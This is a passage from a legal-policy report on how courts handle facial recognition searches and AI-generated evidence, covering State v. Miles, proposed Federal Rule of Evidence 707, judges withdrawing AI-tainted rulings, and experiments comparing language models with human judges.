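The trial court then suppressed the evidence a second time. The disclaimer said officers could not use search results as admissible evidence in a "court filing", and the court held that a warrant application is one. Prosecutors appealed again (No. 116018), arguing among other things that an application is not a court filing in that sense. The second appeal still appears to be pending.

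The disclaimer is a poor basis for the decision because it also barred officers from sharing the report outside their agency. An officer who followed it literally could never tell a judge where a suspect's name came from. The ACLU's argument is better because it holds whether or not an application is a court filing. On that view, Legg's mistake was hiding how uncertain the lead was. Fusion centres could replace the disclaimer with an instruction to disclose the search in any application that relies on it.

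### How a search disappears from the record

Tolbert could challenge the warrant only because prosecutors eventually gave his lawyers the search results. Many defendants never learn that a search took place. According to the ACLU's brief, the Washington Post obtained police records from 15 states on more than 1,000 investigations that used facial recognition, and found that authorities routinely failed to tell the defendants.

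This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a detective gets a name from the software and puts that person's photo in an array shown to a robbery victim, who picks it. The detective reports, truthfully, that the victim identified the suspect. Police then search the suspect's home and find a phone like the stolen one. By trial, the prosecution has a witness and a phone and does not need to rely on the software. The defence lawyer can question the victim's memory, but does not know to argue that the software had picked out a lookalike first.

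Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, writes that officers also conceal searches behind vague phrases such as "investigative means". Lesley cites *People v. Clark* (2025), in which a Michigan court refused a request to find out whether police had used facial recognition, ruling that the request was too speculative. A defendant can hardly make such a request less speculative without the records he is asking for.

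Sometimes the records no longer exist. After a burglary at a clinic in Saint Paul, Minnesota, an analyst ran a facial recognition search on a picture of a man carrying out a television and got 20 booking photographs. She chose Gerald Archambault as a possible match but did not keep the results, so his lawyers could not see who else had been on the list. In September 2024, a judge excluded the facial recognition evidence because the method did not reliably produce accurate results. He let the prosecution continue because an independent tip had also named Archambault. That seems the right outcome, since police had a reason to suspect him without the search.

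Disclosure after a conviction often comes too late. The *Brady* duty covers only material evidence, meaning evidence with a reasonable probability of changing the result. Florida police identified Willie Lynch as a possible drug dealer through a search that gave him only one star for confidence, and did not tell him about it before his trial. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), an appeal court found no *Brady* violation because he had not shown that disclosure would probably have changed the outcome. Courts judge materiality against the rest of the evidence, so the more ordinary evidence police collect after a search, the less the search seems to matter, even if it led them to all of that evidence.

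### Arteaga and the thirteen items

Pretrial disclosure largely avoids this problem, because the defence can investigate the search before anyone knows how strong the rest of the case will look. The leading ruling is the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Detectives had identified Francisco Arteaga as a robbery suspect through a facial recognition search, and a trial judge had denied his request for information about it. The appeal court ordered the prosecution to produce all thirteen items on his list, which fall into six groups:

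| Items | How the defence can use them |
|---|---|
| The software's name, maker and version, its error rates and its results in NIST tests | To find out whether anyone has tested this version and how often it picks the wrong person |
| The original picture and every edited copy | To check whether someone changed the face before the search, for example by brightening or sharpening it |
| The matched photograph and the list of candidates, with ranks and scores | To see who else resembled the culprit and whether the accused came first or far down the list |
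| The size, sources and upkeep of the database | To estimate how many lookalikes a search would return, and whether the culprit might be missing |
| The analyst's report, notes and training | To question the person who chose one candidate from the list |
| The source code and the facial features that the program measures | To look for mistakes in the program itself |

The candidate list is probably the most useful item for most defendants, because it names other possible suspects and doesn't take an expert to understand. The list of facial features may be the least useful, because a neural network does not work from such a list.

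Arteaga won partly because an expert had explained why he needed each kind of information. The defendant in *Pickett* had used the same approach to get access to DNA software. After Arteaga's win, other defendants asked for the same thirteen items without that explanation.

### State v. Miles: a minimum for most cases

One of them was Tybear Miles, charged with a murder in Jersey City in 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched video from two blocks away, recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy", and gave police the man's Instagram name. An officer ran the profile photograph through a facial recognition system and reported a "positive match" with Miles. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the results were less clear, with Miles ranked eighth out of ten in one search and pictures of him taking the first five places in another. The State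 Police had no record of a request in the case, so it was uncertain where the results came from.

Prosecutors argued that the searches were irrelevant because the State would not mention them at trial and the informant would have led police to Miles anyway. The State of New Jersey's *Appellant's Response to Amicus Brief* (2026) also notes that prosecutors had already handed over the officer's report, the Instagram photograph and the candidate list. The Attorney General took a more moderate position, conceding that disclosing basic information about a search was prudent and much less burdensome than disclosing the program's inner workings.

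The court ruled unanimously on 24 June 2026 that the defence is not automatically entitled to the thirteen items. But it ordered prosecutors to identify the software, the database and the operator, to hand over publicly available error rates, and to show how they had used the system, including the original picture, any edited copies and the matches. It said this basic information is the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. The court did not order prosecutors to disclose the source code at this stage. Miles can ask for it again if he shows a particular need, but his lawyer had told the court that he did not know how helpful the code would be.

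The court thought Miles could use the information to challenge the witnesses' identifications, criticise the investigation and suggest that someone else was guilty. The last use may be limited, because police had searched for a match to the Instagram picture, not to a picture of the gunman. One of the other candidates might be the real "Fat Daddy", but that would not make him the killer. The information is more useful for questioning how police settled on Miles. No witness had identified him as the shooter, and someone at the scene had given an officer a note naming a man called Collins.

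### Disclosure rules and the objections to them

A statute could spare defendants from having to win this argument case by case. Maryland, Montana and Washington require police to disclose facial recognition searches to defendants before trial, according to Reason's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Transparency for Facial Recognition Evidence* (2026). Lesley would go further and follow an Idaho law on pretrial risk scores, which gives defendants all the records about a tool and stops anyone from using trade secrets to block access. (EPIC's preferred solution is a complete ban on facial recognition, which would also end its use for finding missing leads in serious cases.)

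In its *Miles* brief, the association of the state's police chiefs objected to releasing source code for a tool that had played a minimal role and that the jury would not hear about (NJSACOP, 2025). Prosecutors added that the technology changes quickly and that they might be unable to produce everything on a fixed list. These are reasonable objections to demanding the code in every case, but they do not apply to disclosing a photograph and a list of names that police already have.

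Trade secrecy is an even weaker objection to basic disclosure. Lesley reports that New York prosecutors cited it when they refused to give details of a face search in a 2019 case about a stolen pair of socks. But a candidate list reveals very little about how a program works. A court may need to restrict who can see the list, because it includes the names and faces of innocent people.

Prosecutors also cannot disclose searches they do not know about. News 5 Cleveland found that Cuyahoga County had run 975 searches for 158 police agencies in nearly six months, but officials would not name the agencies. Cleveland's public safety director said the city was not using the technology, although a Cleveland detective had relied on it in Tolbert's case. The fusion centre could solve much of this problem by saving each set of results under a case number and sending a copy to the prosecutor. This would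 not be much work, because the centre runs only about five searches a day.

An officer applying for a warrant could disclose what matters in a few sentences: which picture police searched with, how many people the search returned, where the suspect ranked, and what evidence other than his appearance supports the match. Police can fairly object that they do not normally have to tell a judge how they first came across a suspect. If Legg had left out the identification and explained instead that the front door opened only into Apartment 1, he could have asked for the warrant without relying on the software. But Tolbert's lawyers would have needed to know about the software search, in case it had influenced a witness or stopped detectives from investigating anyone else.

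## Proposed Rule 707: admitting AI output at trial

Prosecutors who find a suspect through facial recognition often leave the search out of the trial, as they planned to do in *Tolbert*. But lawyers sometimes want the jury to see a program's conclusion, and the judge must then decide whether to admit it as evidence. In federal courts, an expert's opinion must first pass a reliability test, but a program's conclusion might avoid that test if no expert presents it. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a draft of Federal Rule of Evidence 707 to close this gap. Its drafters have since rewritten it, and neither version is in force.

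### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Ordinary witnesses testify mainly about what they saw or heard. Experts may also give opinions based on specialised knowledge, which jurors usually cannot check for themselves, so Rule 702 makes the judge check them first. Whoever offers the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony has enough facts or data behind it;
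- the expert used reliable principles and methods;
- the expert applied them reliably to this case.

The Supreme Court explained the judge's task in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The lower courts had rejected the families' experts under the *Frye* test of general acceptance. The Court held that Rule 702 had replaced that test, and that general acceptance was only one factor alongside testing, peer review, error rates and standards, none of which is decisive. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who are not scientists, in that case an analyst of tyre failures.

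With software, reliable application is often the hardest requirement to meet, because a tool with a low average error rate may make more errors on a blurred picture or a complex DNA mixture. Many judges used to leave such questions to the jury. A 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to Rule 702 to make clear that judges must decide them first.

### Output without an expert

An expert who relies on an AI tool has to show that the tool is reliable. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, described two ways a party might avoid this requirement. The party could submit the output directly, with a written certificate that the record is authentic, or call a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

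The party would then usually have to show only that the output is relevant and authentic, according to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). Output is authentic if it is what the party claims it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the output of a computer process with evidence that the process gives accurate results, and that evidence need only be strong enough that a reasonable jury could believe it. Under Rule 702, the judge must personally find the method reliable.

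Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the extreme example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). No rule squarely prevents this, though most judges would probably find a way to stop it, for instance under Rule 403, which lets them exclude evidence that is more misleading than useful. A neat report from an established forensic product would be less obviously objectionable.

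Bellin would look to hearsay law for a solution. Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement that a party uses to prove that what it asserts is true, and courts generally exclude it. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. This reasoning is odd, since the lack of cross-examination is the usual argument for excluding hearsay. A better reason is that the federal rules define hearsay as a person's statement. Bellin's approach would therefore require changing that definition or adding a new rule alongside it.

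### Puloka and Weber

Two state rulings from 2024 show how judges have dealt with AI evidence when an expert did present it.

In *State v. Puloka*, Joshua Puloka argued self-defence at his trial in Washington State for killing three people outside a bar. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that a videographer had sharpened with commercial AI software. The prosecution's video analyst testified that the new version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. The program had generated the added pixels from patterns it had learned from other videos, and Puloka's expert did not know which videos the developer had used to train it.

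Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version under the *Frye* test, which Washington still uses, because forensic video analysts had not accepted the method. He also worried that it would confuse the jury. The ruling did Puloka fairly little harm, because the original recording was still available. It also shows that a strict rule on AI evidence can work against defendants as well as prosecutors.

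*Matter of Weber* was a New York dispute about whether a trustee had lost money by keeping a property in the Bahamas for too long. A damages expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, but could not remember what he had typed or say which sources it had used. Judge Jonathan Schopf tried a similar calculation on three court computers, asking Copilot what $250,000 invested in a certain index fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000.

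These answers differ by only about 0.3%, but a calculation from published prices should give the same result every time. Even three identical answers would not have proved much, because a program can repeat a mistake. Schopf rejected the expert's damages figure, partly for other reasons. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should then hold a hearing on whether it is reliable enough to admit.

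In both cases, a person had to defend the output, and the judge learned a great deal from the questions he could not answer. If a paralegal in a federal case had instead handed in a page from Copilot, she could truthfully have said that she typed the question and printed the reply. The judge could have asked for more, but no rule clearly required her to provide it.

### The proposal and the comments

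The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel of judges and lawyers that includes the Justice Department and a federal defender, drafts changes to the federal rules. A Standing Committee reviews the drafts, and those it approves go on to the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department opposed.

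The comment period ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, with hearings on 15 and 29 January. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 that arrived by the deadline, 3 supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to send the rule forward. Members preferred a rewritten version but agreed that the changes were too large to adopt without another round of comments. They also wanted to hear from AI experts and trial lawyers first. The Standing Committee took no action on the rule in June.

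### The two drafts compared

| | Published draft (August 2025) | Redraft (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence without an expert, if Rule 702 would cover it coming from a witness | The product of "artificial intelligence", on the same condition |
| Definition | None | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people |
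| Standard | The four requirements of Rule 702, by cross-reference | The same four requirements, written out |
| Proof of reliability | No particular kind | Ordinarily an expert who explains how the system reliably produced the evidence, but other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| What is exempt | Output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales | Facts that a court may accept without proof |
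| Notice | Not in the text | Reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond |

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' trial lawyers, argued that the term could impose expert standards on surveillance footage and location data, which courts admit every day. The draft partly answered this by covering only evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if it came from a witness, which excludes ordinary footage. But lawyers could still dispute that condition case by case. The new wording is meant to leave out faxes, emails and plain copies of a phone's contents.

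However, the redraft's narrower focus on AI would probably exclude the false shortfalls produced by the Post Office's Horizon system, which was ordinary accounting software. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee, suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her wording seems better because it depends on what the output is used for, and a wrong conclusion can do the same harm whether or not the program counts as AI. The rule would still need to distinguish a conclusion, such as naming a suspect's accomplices from the pattern of his calls, from a simple record, such as a list of those calls.

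The committee also replaced the vague exception for simple instruments with one for judicial notice, which lets a court accept a fact that nobody can reasonably dispute. Courts already do this with distances from Google Maps. The Justice Department objected that judicial notice is too subjective to protect technologies that courts have long accepted. Roth expected some uncertainty until judges settled on which technologies qualify.

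The notice requirement may help opponents as much as any other change, because a lawyer who first sees an AI report during trial has no time to find an expert. Roth wanted a good-cause exception, since defendants may not know before trial that they will need their own expert.

### A face match under each draft

Suppose a federal prosecutor in a bank robbery case offers a single page showing a picture from the bank's camera next to the defendant's mugshot. The page has no caption, score or list of other candidates. A technician testifies that she ran a facial recognition search on the camera picture and printed the result. She doesn't know how the program compares faces or how often it is wrong. Under the present rules, her testimony might be enough to authenticate the page.

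Both drafts should cover the page, though the prosecutor might argue that it states no conclusion and that jurors can compare two photographs without an expert. The page is a search result, and the software's selection of this mugshot from a large database is itself a conclusion. A human examiner who testified to the same match would normally have to qualify as an expert. If the prosecutor showed the jury the same two pictures without mentioning the search, neither draft would apply, and the jurors would not know that software had picked out the defendant for his resemblance to the robber.

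Under the published draft, the prosecutor would have to prove that the program was reliable, but could choose how. She might offer a government test in which the program performed well on portraits. A careful judge would ask whether those results also hold for a poor picture taken from above. The technician could not answer, but the draft would not require the prosecutor to bring someone who could. It would not require advance notice either, although the ordinary rules of criminal disclosure might.

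The redraft would require the prosecutor to notify the defence and, ordinarily, to provide an expert. According to the committee's explanatory note, the judge should consider:

- whether the data used to train the program represent the people in the case;
- whether anyone has tested the program under similar conditions;
- what records it keeps, and whether someone else could reproduce the result;
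- whether independent evaluators have had access to it;
- whether the other side has received enough information about how it works.

If the program ranked the right person first in 98 of 100 searches with portraits but only 70 of 100 with pictures like the bank's, the judge would need the second figure. The missing candidate list would also count against admitting the page. A judge should probably exclude the page on these facts under either draft, but the redraft makes the judge much more likely to hear those facts.

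If independent laboratories had tested the same version on thousands of similar pictures and found very few errors, the judge could use the exception for other proof to admit the match without an expert. The jury might hear only from the technician, and the defence would have to attack the result with its own expert or with contradictory evidence. The committee suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

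### The need for a human expert

The committee considered requiring an expert in every case to show the judge that the system was reliable. It also considered requiring the expert to testify at trial, so the other side could cross-examine the expert in front of the jury. That would have made Rule 707 little more than a repetition of Rule 702. Members preferred the version that normally requires an expert but allows exceptions.

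The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise, supported the aims of the published draft but argued that its wording would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that it would give parties a recognised way to use AI without an expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this." She is right that the draft would add a requirement where none clearly exists. But the critics may be right about incentives, because a lawyer who now hires an expert out of caution might skip that expense if an official rule described how to proceed without one. The redraft largely addresses this by normally requiring an expert.

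The main argument against always requiring an expert is that good tests can be better evidence than a good witness. Experts are also expensive. Some critics of the published draft feared that the cost of analysing complex AI systems would favour rich litigants, and requiring an expert would add to that cost for a defendant or small business with useful AI evidence of its own. But if a company could submit its own favourable studies without an expert, the other side would have to pay someone to find faults in them.

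An expert may be unable to explain why a neural network matched two particular faces. Under the committee's note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it seldom errs. The expert would then mainly explain the tests and say whether they resemble the case. This is a narrower job than explaining the program's reasoning, but a technician cannot do it, and a written study completed before the crime is not enough by itself.

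Roth assumed that the redraft's word "provide" would let a party submit the expert's evidence to the judge in writing. Written evidence does not allow for follow-up questions, which exposed the weaknesses in *Weber*. A judge with doubts would do better to call the expert in. The redraft would also leave open whether the Constitution gives criminal defendants a right to confront someone about the software. Courts have mostly denied that right.

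Another objection, made by a witness in the January testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), was that the committee should write standards for machines instead of borrowing "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, answered that an expert who relied on AI would then face one standard for the testimony and another for the AI output. The redraft keeps a single standard and puts machine-specific questions, such as those about training data, in the note.

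### Is a rule needed now?

The Justice Department would rather not have Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that the problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert had not yet appeared in court. She thought judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. The department also worried about the rule's scope, because some tools combine AI with older technology. That concern is reasonable, but Rule 611 is a weak substitute because it lets each judge decide whether to demand an expert and sets no standard of reliability.

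The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that such evidence is already appearing, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that her colleagues were seeing it. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a product that copies data from phones. A plain copy may not need an expert, but if police use an AI tool to infer from the data who is connected to whom, the tool is doing work that an expert would otherwise do.

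A shortage of published rulings is weak evidence that the problem is rare. A lawyer with no clear rule to invoke may not object, and a judge who admits a report without objection has no reason to write an opinion about it. The shortage does make drafting harder, because the committee has few real disputes to test its wording against. LCJ, a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers, asked in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether the courts need either of the committee's AI drafts.

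Rule 707 would also have limited reach. The federal rules of evidence generally do not apply to warrant applications, grand juries, bail hearings or sentencing, so the rule would not have helped Osorio, Tolbert or Loomis even if their cases had been in federal court. It would not directly bind state courts either, though many states model their rules on the federal ones. Its indirect effect could be larger, because a prosecutor who knows a face match would be excluded at trial has a reason to look for better evidence before charging anyone.

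### Deepfakes and the October 2026 meeting

Rule 707 covers output that a party acknowledges came from AI. A separate draft, Rule 901(c), concerns deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings, images or documents that a party presents as genuine. Currently, a witness who recognises the people in a video can often authenticate it, even if the other side has good reason to call it fake. Under the draft, a party who alleges a deepfake would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated the item with generative AI. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Shapiro asked how anyone could meet the first requirement if the best fakes are undetectable. Capra suggested looking at circumstances such as which device the file came from. That would catch a careless forger, but probably not one who had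 planted the file on the right phone.

The committee has held this draft back because few judges have encountered the problem. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had dealt with a deepfake challenge. A narrow majority of the other respondents still wanted the rules amended. Furman worried that waiting could leave the courts unprepared, because a new rule takes years to come into force.

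On 15 October 2026, the committee heard expert panels on both drafts in Boston. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that the panelists had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Representatives of OpenAI and Meta warned that judges would find it increasingly hard to tell whether recordings were genuine. But the committee appeared split on whether to act, and it does not seem to have voted to publish either draft. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

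Furman had told the committee in May that a rule published that summer could not take effect before 1 December 2028. If the committee published either draft in the summer of 2027, the rule could not take effect until at least December 2029.

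## Withdrawn rulings: judges who use generative AI

Rule 707 would govern AI output that a party offers as evidence, but not text that a judge's staff generate while writing a ruling. Nobody outside the judge's chambers normally knows when this happens. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out false quotations and facts. Both later confirmed that someone on their staff had used generative AI, software that writes text on request.

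### The New Jersey and Mississippi orders

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued one of the rulings on 30 June 2025, in a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* reported that the ruling contained nonexistent quotations from earlier cases. The defence lawyers wrote to him about the mistakes on 22 July, and he withdrew the opinion.

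In October, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges for an explanation. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had announced the ban only orally. Every draft was supposed to go through several levels of review, including a citation check, but this early draft reached the docket, the court's public record of the case, without that review.

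In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July in a teachers' union's suit against state officials. According to MeriTalk, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted a statute and cited declarations by four people unconnected to the case. The state's lawyers asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it. He called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain them until Grassley wrote to him, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025). Wingate (2025) then disclosed that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to summarise the docket as a basis for the draft, which also went out without its final review.

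Neals put his ban in writing and tightened his review process. Wingate, who did not announce a ban, now has a second law clerk review every draft before he sees it, and his staff print each cited case from a legal database and attach it to the final version.

Printing the cases should expose an invented precedent, but most of the reported errors in Mississippi concerned people, events and the wording of a statute. The second clerk has to compare the draft with the case file to catch those. New Jersey's written ban is also weak, because the intern had already broken the judge's rule and the law school's. A proper review is the better safeguard because it can catch a false quotation even when nobody admits to using AI.

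Both judges blamed human error, which is a fair but incomplete explanation. Neither explained in his letter who had released the draft or whether he had read it himself. A judge who knew the Mississippi case might have noticed four unfamiliar witnesses. If nobody with authority read the order before it took effect, it had no human oversight, even if the judge had already decided the outcome.

### Why a judge's false citation does more harm

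Lawyers have made this mistake much more often. One researcher has collected 1,641 legal decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, most often fake citations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). But the other side and the judge can catch a lawyer's false citation before it affects the result, and the court can punish the lawyer. A judge's order takes effect at once, and the parties must obey it until someone changes it. Judge Scott Schlegel, who advises the American Bar Association's AI task force, said in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, "When judges do it, it becomes the law." That slightly overstates the effect of trial court rulings, which do not bind other judges.

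Lawyers for the parties caught the mistakes in both federal cases, but many litigants have no lawyer. Panelists at a Stanford conference put the share at three-quarters (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). Suppose 100 orders each contain a false citation, and 75 of them go to people without lawyers. If lawyers notice 80% of the errors they receive and people without lawyers notice 10%, they will catch about 28 errors in total and miss the other 72.

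False citations can also enter a ruling when nobody in chambers has used AI, because judges often sign orders drafted by one side's lawyer. Saxena reports that a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking citations the parties had submitted. In Georgia, an appeal court overturned a divorce order that relied on fake case law. Stephen Gillers, a legal ethics professor quoted in the AI Incident Database, says judges have to read the cases they cite. That duty is more useful than a ban on chatbots because it applies no matter who wrote the draft.

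An AI-written ruling may also give reasons that no judge ever formed. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, written reasons let the parties see how far the judge understood and accepted their arguments, and help an appeal court find mistakes. Written reasons can do this only if they describe how someone actually decided the case. Due process also requires a decision to rest on evidence that the parties had a chance to address, and they could not have addressed declarations that were not in the Mississippi case.

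Wingate wrote that the errors did not affect his core legal reasoning or the result. If so, part of the published explanation was not his actual reasoning, and a party considering an appeal could have spent its time attacking grounds that played no part in the decision.

Judges have long let law clerks write first drafts. The Canadian Judicial Council applies the same rule to clerks and computer programs, forbidding judges to delegate a decision to either. In practice, though, a clerk who has read the file can tell the judge where a sentence came from, while one who has pasted in an AI-generated summary may not know. A fluent draft also gives the judge little reason to ask.

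Both judges removed the faulty rulings from public view so that nobody would cite them. Above the Law supports removal because AI tools could otherwise pick up a fake citation from a real court opinion and repeat it. But removal makes a court's mistake harder to study. Mississippi's Attorney General asked Wingate to restore the original, and he refused, although a copy survives as an exhibit to a later motion. A court could instead keep the ruling on the docket with "withdrawn" printed across every page. Some software might miss the warning, but the public could see what had gone wrong.

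### What the new rules say

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. Saxena reports that over 60% had used AI for their work at least once. Thomsen, in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, reports that about a third allowed AI in their chambers and nearly a quarter had no official policy. About 61% either had not been offered training or did not know whether it was available.

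The federal courts sent interim guidance to all judges on 31 July 2025, eleven days after the Mississippi order. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' letter to Grassley (2025), the guidance warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI and urges extreme caution with new legal questions. Under the guidance, users should verify everything the software produces and consider whether to disclose that they used it. The courts have not published the guidance, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. A litigant therefore cannot easily use it to object to what a judge has done. The task force that wrote it hopes to produce more within a year.

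The June 2026 version of California's bill SB 574 would have required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. Assembly committees replaced this requirement with an instruction to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard every two years. The version the governor signed on 30 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), also drops the two-year timetable.

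The remaining law is stricter for lawyers and arbitrators than for judges. Lawyers must tell the court whenever they use generative AI for a document they submit, and must personally verify every citation. Arbitrators, who decide disputes privately outside the courts, may not delegate any part of a decision to AI. Judges have only the older standard, under which they should take reasonable steps to verify AI material and should consider disclosing it when the public will read the result. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, described SB 574 as barring judges from delegating decisions to AI, but in the final law that ban applies only to arbitrators.

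The Supreme Court of the Philippines went further in a framework it issued on 18 February 2026. According to Advocates Philippines' *SC Approves Human-Centered AI Rules; Affirms Human Judgment In Courts*, the full court must authorise a tool before anyone uses it, and pilot tests must come before wider rollout. Users must disclose the tool, its version, its purpose and how closely a person supervised it.

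UNESCO issued guidelines for courts in December 2025. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, the revised draft from May 2025 would have had judges put generated text in quotation marks and cite the chatbot as its source. The commission's own proposal for Victoria would ban AI from judicial decision-making but allow "supportive" uses. It is less strict about disclosure, since courts would publish a list of their AI tools instead of announcing AI use in each case.

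| | What it forbids | What the judge must verify | Whether parties must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, after SB 574 | For judges, mainly entering confidential information in public tools and unlawful discrimination | Reasonable steps to check all generated material, including drafts by staff | No, but judges should consider it |
| Philippines | AI as the sole basis for a decision, and tools the court has not authorised | People supervise the tool and answer for its output | Yes, with the tool, version, purpose and level of oversight |
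| UNESCO draft (May 2025) | Entering personal or confidential data in outside tools | All output before use | Yes, by marking generated text |
| US federal interim guidance | Nothing outright, but it warns against delegating core functions | All output, independently | No, but users should consider it |
| Victoria (proposal) | Delegating the decision | All output | Not case by case |

The bans on delegation are hard to enforce because none of these rules sets out how to tell whether a judge has delegated a decision. A judge who reads a generated draft, agrees with it and signs it has arguably not used AI as the "sole basis" for the ruling. Wisconsin's court had the same difficulty in *Loomis* when it allowed judges to consider a risk score but not to let it determine the sentence. New South Wales has a clearer rule, which bars judges from using generative AI to analyse evidence, formulate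 reasons or even proofread a judgment. The rule also denies them some fairly harmless help.

### Telling the parties

The Supreme Court of Victoria opposes compulsory disclosure when AI has only supported a decision. It told the Victorian Law Reform Commission that a court's reasons stand on their own and that an appeal can correct any errors in them. Similarly, judges in England and Wales generally need not describe the research behind a judgment. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, promises that AI will support judicial decisions without replacing them.

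This argument works best for a well-funded party with a good lawyer. A tenant without a lawyer is unlikely to discover that a case cited in the judgment does not exist, and an appeal costs money. A notice disclosing the use of AI would at least show people which rulings need checking. The New York City Bar Association's working group on courts and AI thought disclosure would also help appeal courts and let the public object to inappropriate tools.

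However, a duty to disclose every use of AI would soon become meaningless, because every ruling would carry the same notice. Neals pointed out that ordinary legal research tools now include AI that users cannot avoid, and both judges' citation checkers contain it.

A narrower duty could cover the uses that matter most to a fair hearing. A judge in the Netherlands used ChatGPT to find the average price of electricity and the lifespan of solar panels. These facts were in dispute, and either side might have had better figures. Under SB 574, arbitrators may not rely on generated information from outside the record unless they tell the parties first and, as far as practical, let them comment. The same rule would suit judges. Courts could also require judges to disclose when AI has drafted the findings of fact or the reasons, which would have covered the Mississippi order without requiring a notice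 for a spelling check.

Judges also need their staff to tell them when they have used generative AI. New South Wales requires judges to make staff disclose any use of it for research, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission would encourage judges and staff to discuss such use. An intern who fears punishment may still say nothing, so a judge who bans AI has more reason to check drafts as if someone had used it.

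### Experiments with models as judges

Researchers have also tested language models on whole decisions. For *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the decision under appeal followed precedent, though legally only precedent should have mattered.

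The human judges had responded to sympathy but not noticeably to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, and Posner and Saran could not make it act more like the judges by changing its instructions. They called GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rule and ignores everything else.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated an earlier exercise with newer models and a more ordinary problem, deciding which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so about half the time.

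These results seriously challenge the claim that human judges apply the law more faithfully. But the experimenters supplied the facts, and in most trials the hard part is working out what happened and whom to believe. The Mississippi order got basic facts of that kind wrong. The judges in the experiments also knew that nobody's liberty or money depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care than usual.

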